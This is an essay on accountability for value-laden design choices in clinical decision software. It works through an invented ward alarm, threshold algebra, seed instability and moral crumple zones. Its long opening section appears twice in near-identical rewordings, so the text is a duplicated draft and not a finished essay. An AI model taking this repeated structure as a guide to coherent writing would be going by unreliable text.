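# Who answers for the design of optimised decision systems: objectives, weights and override rules

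## Which choices in an optimised decision system are value judgements?

An optimised decision system is software that scores, ranks or recommends to do as well as possible on a stated measure. Hospitals use them to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, to sort arrivals by urgency and to decide who gets the next donated organ. Some are machine-learning models, which fit large numbers of parameters to past records. Others are statistical scores, which are short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper. Some of the best-documented medical systems are of this older kind. Both kinds depend on design choices, which people make before any case arises. They decide what the system optimises (its objective), how much one outcome counts against another (its weights), the score at which it acts (its threshold), and who may depart from its output and on what grounds (its override rule).

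A value judgement is about what matters and how much, while a factual judgement is about what is the case or what will happen. Most design choices involve both. This is easiest to see in a small system, so the example below is an invented ward alarm.

### Building a ward alarm

Suppose a hospital wants software that monitors the pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results of every patient on its general wards, and pages a nurse when a patient seems likely to deteriorate.

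The designers first need to choose an event to predict. Hospital records don't list "deterioration" itself, but they do list deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. The designers can use the records to work out how often each event happened, how well a falling blood pressure predicts it, and even how far transfers depend on whether intensive care has a free bed. But suppose a patient with terminal cancer has chosen comfort care and dies on the ward as expected. Whether the designers should count that death as one the alarm ought to have caught is a value judgement, and more records would not settle it.

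The team must also choose the alarm's time horizon, such as whether it predicts events in the next six hours or the next forty-eight. The team can use past data to measure how accuracy changes as the window grows, and can time how long a response team takes to reach the bed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that developers of clinical models state their population and horizon and test the predictions at the stage of care where staff will use them. For a tool meant to work before anyone has noticed a problem, that means testing on the hours before the first recorded suspicion or the first relevant test order. These are factual questions, but it is a value judgement to choose between an early, less precise warning that pulls nurses away from other patients and a later, more precise one that will come too late for some patients.

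The weights are also value judgements, and a team can easily set them without noticing. If the team trains the model on "death or transfer to intensive care", it gives a death and a transfer the same weight, though it could have counted a death as ten transfers. It must also weigh a missed patient against a false alarm, which takes a nurse's time, may lead to a needless blood test, and makes staff somewhat less willing to hurry to the next page. The hospital can count the minutes and tests, and a trial could estimate how many deaths the early visits avert, but these measurements don't determine how much staff time and testing is justified to avert one death. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains formally that Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, needs a cost function as well as the statistics. The user must supply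 this function, which assigns a loss to every pairing of an action with a patient's true state.

### From weights to a threshold

With the weights in hand, the threshold follows by algebra. Let p be the patient's risk, and suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that among patients with a score of 10% about one in ten does go on to deteriorate. Let B be the benefit of paging a nurse to a patient who is deteriorating, compared with not paging. Let H be the harm of paging a nurse to a patient who is not. An alert is worthwhile on average when

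p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, so the alarm should sound when p exceeds H / (B + H). Dividing top and bottom by H, and writing r for the ratio B / H, gives

threshold = 1 / (1 + r).

If the hospital judges that catching one true case is worth nine false alarms, then r = 9 and the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a nurse is paged to 100 patients who each have a risk of exactly 10%, ten visits bring a benefit of nine units each and ninety bring a harm of one unit each, so total benefit equals total harm at the threshold. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests models that screen for opioid misuse, uses the formula in reverse to calculate the ratio from the threshold. A cut-off of 10% implies a ratio of 9, one of 25% implies a ratio of 3, and one of 50% treats the two errors as equally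 bad. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* gives the example of a clinician who is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer and should therefore biopsy at a risk of 10%, though other reasonable clinicians may choose a different threshold.

The formula goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it for the choice between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that it rests on four outcomes: treated and ill, treated and well, untreated and ill, untreated and well. B is the difference that treatment makes to the ill, and H is the difference it makes to the well. The derivation assumes that the value of each outcome stays the same whatever p is. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this fails where doctors define the disease by the very event that treatment should prevent,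 as with a recurrent blood clot, because the event is then counted twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. For those cases they derive a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. They also multiply this threshold by a factor for how heavily the particular patient weighs treatment harm against the disease.

The ward alarm is close to their problem case. B must be the benefit of a nurse's visit, which may be small even when the event is terrible. A team that sets B to the badness of death, without asking how often a page prevents one, will set the threshold far too low, a factual error that a trial could correct.

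Deriving a cut-off from the data still sets a value for r, even though some teams do it to avoid choosing one. A common method takes the score at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most, and analysts often label the result "optimal". *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines the net benefit of a model as the share of patients it flags correctly minus the share it flags wrongly, with the wrong flags multiplied by the odds at the threshold, which is 1/r. Maximising the difference between the two rates is equivalent to maximising net benefit with r set to the number of well patients for each ill one. If 2% of ward patients deteriorate, the "optimal" threshold for a calibrated model is therefore 2%, and r is 49, a value that may be right but that nobody at the hospital chose.

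*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* shows that thresholds for the same model can be chosen on very different grounds. The study assessed one model at three thresholds: the cut-off just described; 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians would reportedly treat; and a level chosen so that no demographic group would have more missed infections than under its physicians. In one hospital programme, the clinical team that will receive the alerts chooses the threshold. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the programme's developers first show the team the number of alerts and the accuracy at several thresholds.

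The last part of the alarm is the override rule. It might let a nurse who has looked at the patient silence the alarm but require the nurse to record a reason, and require a doctor to countersign if the same patient sets it off again within twelve hours. The hospital will learn from the log how often a silenced alarm preceded a collapse and how many minutes the countersigning took, but not how many of those minutes are justified to prevent one mistake, or whether a patient's wish to stay out of intensive care is reason enough to silence the alarm for good.

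### Values in the rest of the machinery

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, find value judgements at every step from a real-world problem to the system's answer, beyond the obvious ones in the objective and the threshold. An optimisation model has an objective, a decision variable (what the model can set) and constraints (limits that every solution must respect). The choice of decision variable reflects assumptions about who controls what. In the ward alarm, the decision variable is whether to page a nurse. The model cannot recommend hiring more nurses, because that choice lies outside it.

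Changing a value from an objective to a constraint, or the reverse, can greatly change the result. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. In one, a private firm maximises profit while meeting a contractual minimum of service in poor neighbourhoods. In the other, a public agency maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but the firm has no reason to provide more than the minimum. The designers of the ward alarm face a similar choice. If they cap it at twenty pages a shift, the system ignores the demand on nurses' time until the cap is reached, then sends no more pages, however ill a patient is. If they instead include a small penalty for each page in the objective, the system can still send a page about a very high-risk patient on a busy night.

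Laufer and colleagues then turn to measurement, where proxies and errors enter, and to computing, where modellers often replace a hard problem with an easier one or accept an answer close to the best. Someone has to decide how close is close enough. Finally, they warn against treating "optimal" as a justification. They point out that if one swaps "minimise" for "maximise" in any model, the worst available decision becomes the optimal one. "Optimal" means only that a decision does best on the stated measure, not that the measure is a good one.

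Leaving a factor out of an optimisation model can be a value judgement or an oversight. A shirt maker that minimises the cost of its cloth may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. It may not have known about the conditions, or it may have known and left them out of the model on purpose. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell carelessness from intent by inspecting the model. An investigator needs evidence about the people who built it and what they considered.

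Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty, where the system has yet to learn some feature of its environment, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists for it to learn. More data reduces uncertainty but does little to resolve indeterminacy, which is why it so often fails to end arguments about design. They take their idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, for whom a choice is hard when the options are on a par, meaning that they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal either. A quieter ward and an earlier rescue may be on a par in this sense. Chang was describing choices made by a single person, whereas Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose interests and power differ, which makes the choice political.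 They conclude that developers should open channels for feedback and dissent instead of settling the matter on other people's behalf.

Dobbe and colleagues reject the rival view that r has a right value, which designers are merely unsure of and a system could infer from how people behave. They object that behaviour may be too sparse to learn from, or that watching it closely enough may be unacceptable. People's behaviour may also differ from their considered judgement. In a small experiment reported in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate students, nearly all of them doctors, when they would treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Their decisions on sample patients implied a threshold of about 36%. When they listed the harms of each error, discussed them and divided 100 points among them, the threshold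 was about 50%. A system that learned from their behaviour would adopt the lower figure, but it is far from clear that this figure reflects what they valued. Responsibility can be assigned without settling the philosophical dispute, because on either view someone has to pick a number without knowing that it is right.

### The reply that it is mostly engineering

An engineer could fairly object that this makes every setting sound like an ethical choice. Most settings in a machine-learning system are technical, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the training process and that nobody has a moral view about. If a hospital sent every such setting to an ethics committee, it would never finish building the alarm, and the committee would soon stop reading the submissions.

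The objection holds for many settings. A simple test is whether informed people who agree on the facts would still disagree about the setting. Two engineers who differ over the learning rate expect an experiment to show who was right. But two nurses could agree on exactly how many false alarms a threshold of 10% will produce and how many patients it will save, and one could still want 5%. They disagree about how to weigh false alarms against patients saved, which no experiment can settle.

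There is decent evidence that this kind of persistent disagreement exists in medicine. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) offered people a choice between two bowel scans. The better scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened, but would send some healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for the extra cancer found, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer. Participants were told that one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel, so the patients' figure would mean eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Some of the gap was about facts. Of 47 people who at first refused to name any limit in the cancer scenario, 16 named one after extra slides spelled out the harms. The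 test therefore needs the word "informed", but the other 31 still refused to name a limit.

Professionals also differ among themselves. Jacobs and colleagues gave two groups of students the same decision about switching HIV patients to a costlier treatment, and the groups arrived at thresholds of 24% and 46%. The second fell to about 42% when its members weighed the harms again. Little should be concluded from the size of the gap, because the groups had only twelve and thirteen members, one met in person and the other online, and the different groups ended up close together on tuberculosis. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the panel. This shows that physicians can disagree even when they all read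 the same facts, but not how common such splits are in ordinary practice, because the researchers had picked difficult cases. They also ran each case ten times through twelve language models and found that a model tends to give the same answer every time, even where physicians divide. Using a single model or threshold therefore applies one view to every patient, including in cases where the doctors on a ward would have made different choices.

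The random seed complicates this test, because no informed person prefers one seed to another, yet the choice can change what the system recommends. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort developers' choices into intentional ones, conventional ones that follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones such as the seed, though they add that few choices, if any, fall wholly into one class. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models that predict death after a heart attack 100 times. With the data held fixed, changing only the seed could move a patient's estimated risk in a neural network about as much as a fresh sample of training data would. For patients near the threshold, that can flip the recommendation. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary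 Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several medical imaging models from different random starts. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the diagnosis depended on the copy for between 1.2% and 50% of samples, depending on the dataset and type of model.

The choice of seed remains technical, but informed people can disagree about whether to accept a system in which some patients' care depends on the seed. Miller and Blume would prefer the more stable model when accuracy is similar, which in their tests was plain logistic regression. Lockfisch and colleagues would run several copies of the model and pass a case to a human expert when the copies disagree, which takes up the expert's time. The test should therefore cover the policy behind a setting as well as the setting itself.

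Philosophers of science have argued for a broader version of this point. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats even the choice between clean data and representative data as value-laden. In the ward alarm, dropping every patient with missing measurements would make the records cleaner, but they would include fewer of the patients whom staff measure least. I would class that choice as a value judgement because identifiable people bear the resulting errors.

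## Which choices in an optimised decision system are value judgements?

An optimised decision system is software that scores, ranks or recommends in order to get the best result on a stated measure. Hospitals use such systems to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, to sort arrivals by urgency and to help decide who gets the next donated organ. Some are machine-learning models, which fit large numbers of parameters to past records. Others are statistical scores, short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper, and some of the best-documented medical systems are of this older kind. Before the first patient arrives, somebody has made several design choices for either kind of system. These set the measure to optimise (the objective), how much one outcome counts against another (the weights), the score at which the system acts (the threshold), and who may depart from its output and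 on what grounds (the override rule).

A value judgement is about what matters and how much, while a factual judgement is about what is true or what will happen. Most design choices involve both. This is easiest to see in a system small enough to examine part by part, such as the invented ward alarm below.

### Building a ward alarm

Suppose a hospital wants software that monitors the pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results of every patient on its general wards and pages a nurse when a patient seems likely to deteriorate.

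The designers first need an event to predict. The hospital records deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care, but not "deterioration" itself. Each of these events is a proxy for deterioration, meaning a measurable stand-in for it. From the records, the designers can learn how often each event happened, how well falling blood pressure predicts it, and how far transfers depend on whether intensive care had a free bed. But suppose a patient with terminal cancer has chosen comfort care and dies on the ward as expected. The designers could not learn from more records whether that death should count as a failure of the alarm.

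The alarm also needs a time horizon, such as the next six hours or the next forty-eight. The team can use past data to measure how accuracy changes as the window grows, and it can time how long a response team takes to reach the bed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that developers of clinical models declare their population and horizon and test the predictions at the stage of care where staff will use them. For a tool meant to work before anyone has noticed a problem, that means testing on the period before the first recorded suspicion or the first relevant test order. This work is factual, but the team must still weigh an early, vague warning that pulls nurses away from other patients against a sharper one that reaches some patients too late.

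The weights are also value judgements, and a team can easily set them without noticing. If it trains the model on "death or transfer to intensive care", it gives a death and a transfer the same weight, though it could have counted a death as ten transfers. It must also weigh a missed patient against a false alarm, which takes up a nurse's time, perhaps leads to a needless blood test, and makes staff less willing to hurry to the next alert. The hospital can count the minutes and the tests, and a trial could estimate how many deaths the early visits avert, but these measurements don't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avert one death. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that Bayesian decision theory, a standard account of choice under uncertainty, needs a cost function as well as statistics. The user has to supply this function,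 which assigns a loss to every pairing of an action with a patient's true state.

### From weights to a threshold

With the weights in hand, the threshold follows by algebra. Let p be the patient's risk, and suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that among patients with a score of 10% about one in ten does go on to deteriorate. Let B be the benefit of paging a nurse to a patient who is deteriorating, compared with not paging. Let H be the harm of paging a nurse to a patient who is not. An alert is worthwhile on average when

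p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, so the alarm should sound when p exceeds H / (B + H). Dividing top and bottom by H, and writing r for the ratio B / H, gives

threshold = 1 / (1 + r).

If the hospital holds that catching one true case is worth nine false alarms, then r = 9 and the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a nurse is paged to 100 patients who each have a risk of exactly 10%, ten visits bring a benefit of nine units each and ninety bring a harm of one unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests models that screen for opioid misuse, uses the formula in reverse to calculate the ratio from the threshold. A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9, one of 25% implies a ratio of 3, and one of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.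 *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* gives the example of a clinician who is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer and so should biopsy at a risk of 10%, though other reasonable clinicians may choose a different threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for the choice between treating and not treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that the derivation assumes the value of each outcome does not depend on p. They argue that this assumption fails where doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the calculation then counts the event twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. For those cases they derive a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. They also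 multiply the threshold by how heavily the particular patient weighs treatment harm against the disease, so doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

The ward alarm is close to their problem case. B must be the benefit of a nurse's visit, which may be small even when the event is terrible. A team that uses the harm of a death as B, without asking how often paging a nurse prevents one, will set the threshold far too low. This is a factual error that a trial could correct.

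Some teams try to avoid choosing r by taking a threshold straight from the data. A common method uses the score at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. Analysts often call this threshold "optimal", but it still implies a weight. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines a model's net benefit as the share of patients it flags correctly minus the share it flags wrongly, with the wrong flags multiplied by the odds at the threshold, which is 1/r. Maximising the plain difference between the two rates is equivalent to maximising net benefit with r equal to the number of well patients for each ill one. If 2% of ward patients deteriorate, the "optimal" threshold for a calibrated model is therefore 2%, and r is 49, a value that may be right but that nobody at the hospital chose.

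*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* assessed one model at three thresholds, each chosen on different grounds: that "optimal" cut-off; 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians would reportedly treat; and a level low enough that no demographic group would have more infections missed by the model than by its physicians. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which developers show the clinical team that will receive the alerts how many there would be, and how accurate, at several thresholds, and the team chooses one.

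The last part of the alarm is the override rule. Suppose a nurse who has looked at the patient may silence the alarm but must record a reason, and a doctor must countersign if the same patient sets it off again within twelve hours. The hospital will learn from the log how often a silenced alarm preceded a collapse and how many minutes the countersigning took. The hospital must still decide how many minutes of countersigning are justified to prevent one mistake, and whether a patient's wish to stay out of intensive care is reason enough to silence the alarm permanently.

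### Values in the rest of the machinery

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, find value judgements at every stage between a real-world problem and the answer on a screen, as well as in the obvious places, the objective and the threshold. An optimisation model has an objective, a decision variable (what the model's user can set) and constraints (limits that every solution must respect). The choice of decision variable already involves assumptions about who controls what. In the ward alarm, the decision variable is whether to page a nurse. Hiring more nurses is outside the model, so no solution can include it.

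Moving a value from the objective to a constraint can greatly change the result. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private firm maximises profit subject to a contractual minimum of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but the firm has no reason to provide more than the minimum. Similarly, if the designers of the ward alarm cap it at twenty pages a shift, nurses' time has no weight in the decision to send the first twenty, and no patient, however ill, can trigger a twenty-first. If the designers instead give each page a small penalty in the objective, a patient at very high risk can still trigger one on a busy night.

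Laufer and colleagues then turn to measurement, which introduces proxies and errors, and to computing, where modellers often replace a hard problem with an easier one or accept an answer close to the best, which requires someone to decide how close is close enough. Finally, they caution against treating "optimal" as a justification. An optimal decision scores best on the stated measure, which may be a bad one. They point out that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" in a model makes the worst available decision the optimal one.

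Their most useful point for accountability is that nobody can tell from a model alone whether its builders left something out carelessly or on purpose. For example, a shirt maker that minimises the cost of its cloth may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. It may not have known, or it may have known and deliberately left labour conditions out of the model. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs evidence about the people who built the model and what they considered.

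Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, offer a reason why more information often fails to settle arguments about design. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where the system has yet to learn some feature of its environment, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. Data reduce uncertainty but do little to resolve indeterminacy. Their idea of a hard choice comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they are similarly important but differ so much in kind that neither is better, yet they are not equal. A quieter ward and an earlier rescue may be on a par in this sense. Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from a single person to groups whose interests and power differ, which makes the choice political. They conclude that developers should open channels for feedback and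 dissent instead of settling the matter on other people's behalf.

Dobbe and colleagues describe, but find inadequate, the view that such choices have a best answer. On this view, r has a right value, which the designers are unsure of but a system could infer from how people behave. They object that there may be too little behaviour to learn from, or that watching people closely enough may be unacceptable. A small experiment suggests another difficulty. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate students, nearly all of them doctors, when they would treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Their decisions on sample patients implied a threshold of about 36%. When they listed the harms of each error, discussed them and divided 100 points among them, the threshold was just over 50%. A system that learned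 from behaviour would adopt the lower figure, though it is far from clear that this figure reflects what the doctors valued. Responsibility can be assigned without settling the philosophical dispute, since on either view someone has to pick a number before anyone knows the right one.

### The reply that it is mostly engineering

An engineer could fairly object that this makes every design choice sound like an ethical one. Most settings in a machine-learning system are like the learning rate, the number of layers or the random seed, which is the arbitrary number used to start training. Nobody has a moral reason to prefer one seed to another. If a hospital sent every such setting to an ethics committee, it would never finish building the alarm, and the committee would soon stop reading the submissions.

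The objection is right about many settings. One way to identify the value judgements is to ask whether informed people who agree on the facts would still disagree about the setting. Engineers who disagree about a learning rate expect an experiment to show who was right. But two nurses may agree on exactly how many false alarms a threshold of 10% will produce and how many patients it will save, and one may still prefer 5%. An experiment can't settle their disagreement, because it is about how many false alarms are worth accepting to save a patient.

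There is decent evidence that such persistent disagreement exists in medicine. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered people a choice between two bowel scans. The better scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened, but it would also send more healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for the extra cancer found, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer. At the risk presented in the study, one perforated bowel per 500 colonoscopies, the patients' figure would mean eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Some of the gap was about facts. Of the 47 people who at first refused to name any limit in the cancer scenario, 16 named one after extra slides spelled out the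 harms, but most still refused.

Professionals also differ among themselves. Jacobs and colleagues gave two groups of students the same decision about switching HIV patients to a costlier treatment, and the groups arrived at thresholds of 24% and 46%, the second falling to about 42% when its members weighed the harms again. The size of this gap is weak evidence, because the groups had only twelve and thirteen members, one met in person and the other online, and the different groups ended up close together on tuberculosis. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the panel. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the result doesn't show how common such splits are in ordinary practice, but it does show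 that physicians can disagree even when they all read the same facts. Chandak and colleagues also ran each case ten times through twelve language models, and found that a model tends to repeat the same answer even where physicians divide. A single model or threshold applies one view to all the patients on a ward, where different doctors would have applied several.

The choice of random seed can change a system's recommendation for an individual, though no informed person prefers seed 7 to seed 42. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts developers' choices into intentional ones, conventional ones that follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones such as the seed, and adds that few choices, if any, fall wholly into one class. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models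 100 times to predict death after a heart attack. They found that changing only the seed could move a patient's estimated risk in a neural network about as much as a fresh sample of training data would, which can flip the recommendation for patients near the threshold. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained medical imaging models in batches of 50 that differed only in their random start. Nearly all the models in a batch were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the diagnosis varied between models for 1.2% to 50% of samples, depending on the dataset and architecture.

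Picking the random seed remains a technical matter, but informed people can disagree about whether to accept a system in which some patients' care depends on the seed. Miller and Blume would choose the more stable model when accuracy is similar, which in their tests favoured plain logistic regression. Lockfisch and colleagues would run several models and refer a case to a human expert when the models conflict, which takes up the expert's time. The test should therefore apply to the policy behind a setting as well as to the setting itself.

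*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) counts even the choice between clean data and representative data as value-laden. In the ward alarm, dropping every patient with missing measurements would make the records tidier but leave fewer of the patients whom staff measure least. People who agree on that effect may well disagree about whether it is acceptable, so the choice is not purely technical. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, examines how an algorithm should search for compromises among several goals. Two families of methods reliably find compromises in which no goal can be improved without worsening another, so the aim of finding good compromises does not determine which to use. The remaining reasons, such as how much computing each needs and how easy it is to update, are mostly ones an engineer can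 weigh. Champion also distinguishes methods that need the decision-maker's priorities in advance from methods that present a menu of solutions afterwards. That difference matters more here, because a clinical team can choose from a menu without first writing down its weights.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Asking whose choice a threshold is can mean asking about authority, responsibility or accountability. Authority is the recognised power to make or change a choice. Responsibility is the task of carrying something out, with the credit or blame for how it goes. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a choice to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The holder of a design choice is the named person or body with both the authority to make it and the duty to answer for it, even if other people enter it into the system.

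In the ward alarm example, responsibility, authority and accountability can fall to different people without anybody behaving badly. An engineer at the supplier sets the threshold to 10% because an earlier customer used it. The engineer is responsible for making the software work as specified, but has no authority to decide what a nurse's hour is worth at this hospital. The medical director has that authority because the contract lets the hospital change the threshold, but nobody has told the director that the threshold exists. One night a nurse who has already answered eight false pages finishes dressing a wound before answering the ninth, and the patient the page was about dies. The inquiry calls the nurse, who must account for the delay but had no say over the number of pages. If the inquiry asks why the threshold is 10%, the engineer can explain how the number got into the software, and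 the director can confirm that the hospital was free to change it. Neither can give a reason for r = 9, because neither ever considered whether that was the right value.

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a real project outside medicine, based on interviews with a team that built a classification model for a public-sector platform. One interviewee said that requests reached the developers without enough technical analysis, so when a problem meant going back to the definition, refinement "happened at the development level". The same person had found business rules in the data that even the product team did not know about. No interviewee reported checking the result with citizens. Developers who settle a definition because they cannot continue without one are in practice making the decision, and they may have no authority to make it and no one they must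 explain it to.

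## Why assign responsibility for design and not only for use?

In medicine, the person who acts on a system's output usually answers for what happens next. The argument for also making someone answer for the design has four steps:

1. A design choice applies to every patient the system scores, while a clinician's decision applies to one.
2. The clinician usually cannot see the choice, or cannot change it.
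3. Reviewing cases one at a time will not show whether the choice was a good one.
4. If only the clinician has to answer, nobody answers for the choice.

The argument also assumes that somebody ought to answer for a design choice, which is reasonable if the choice is a value judgement but would be strange for a technical setting such as a learning rate.

### Does the argument hold?

A nurse who misjudges one page puts one patient at risk. A design choice applies to every patient, almost by definition, though it changes the outcome for only some of them. For example, lowering the ward alarm's threshold from 10% to 5% affects only patients whose risk is between 5% and 10%, but it affects all of them, on every ward and every night, and in every other hospital that keeps the supplier's setting.

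Clinicians often know little about the systems they use. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, give the example of software that recommends when a diabetic patient should start insulin. The doctor may know nothing about its training data, and so not realise that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that an endoscopist cannot modify a system's updates, or detect without help that patients have come to differ from those the system was trained on.

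Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue mainly from this opacity. A company sells a system because it can find things that clinicians can't, then relies on them to catch its mistakes. They concede that their argument loses some force if a system can explain its outputs well enough. But the argument about design choices applies even to a transparent system. The ward alarm's threshold is a single number that the hospital could print on every screen. A nurse who knows it is 10% and thinks 5% would be better will still get no page for a patient at 7%. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, set four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A nurse could meet all four conditions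 for every page and still have no say over the threshold.

Smith and colleagues describe why clinicians may find it hard to refuse to use a system whose design they dislike, although in principle they could. A national body has advised that the system may be used, the hospital has paid for it, the doctor's insurer expects doctors to use what the hospital provides, and the patient has asked for it. The developer, by contrast, was free not to sell it.

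The hospital programme described earlier is one exception, because the clinical team that receives the alerts also picks the threshold. The team can see that choice and change it, so it should answer for it, and the argument gives no reason to hold anyone else responsible.

Reviewing individual cases cannot show whether an alarm threshold was set well. Suppose that over a year 100 patients score 8% on the ward alarm, just below its threshold of 10%. If the model is calibrated, about eight of them will deteriorate without a page. A reviewer who examines any one of the eight will find software that worked as specified and a nurse who had no page to answer or override. To judge the threshold, the reviewer must also count the 92 who did not deteriorate. Paging a nurse to all 100 would have produced 92 false alarms and eight true ones, or 11.5 false alarms for each true one. That is too many for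 a hospital that accepts at most nine false alarms per true one, but acceptable for a hospital whose limit is nineteen.

Staff sometimes notice patterns across cases. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed a biomedical scientist whose laboratory had found its software under-reading certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups. An administrator told them that the organisation logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it, and investigates both the algorithm and the users when errors recur. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, consider bias difficult for individual physicians to detect case by case, so they want institutions to monitor it using local validation results and audits of patient subgroups. Pooling cases can reveal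 an error rate that no single review would show, but someone must still decide which rate is acceptable and defend that decision.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it the "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes when the decisive judgements were made earlier, in design and authorisation. His main example is an invented city whose software coordinates traffic, policing and budgets. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although no single decision looks wrong and nothing has malfunctioned. Because the city is invented, the example isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show why a search for faulty decisions could miss it.

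### The moral crumple zone

Holding only the clinician responsible can also direct blame at the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and the technological system appears faultless.

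One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. Once the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. Long before the flight, somebody had decided how the computer would treat such readings. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots. The certification rules also tended to place responsibility on the pilot, because they counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over.

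Elish finds a similar pattern in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the plant needed. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to an explanation that leaves out the people who designed the control room and managed the plant.

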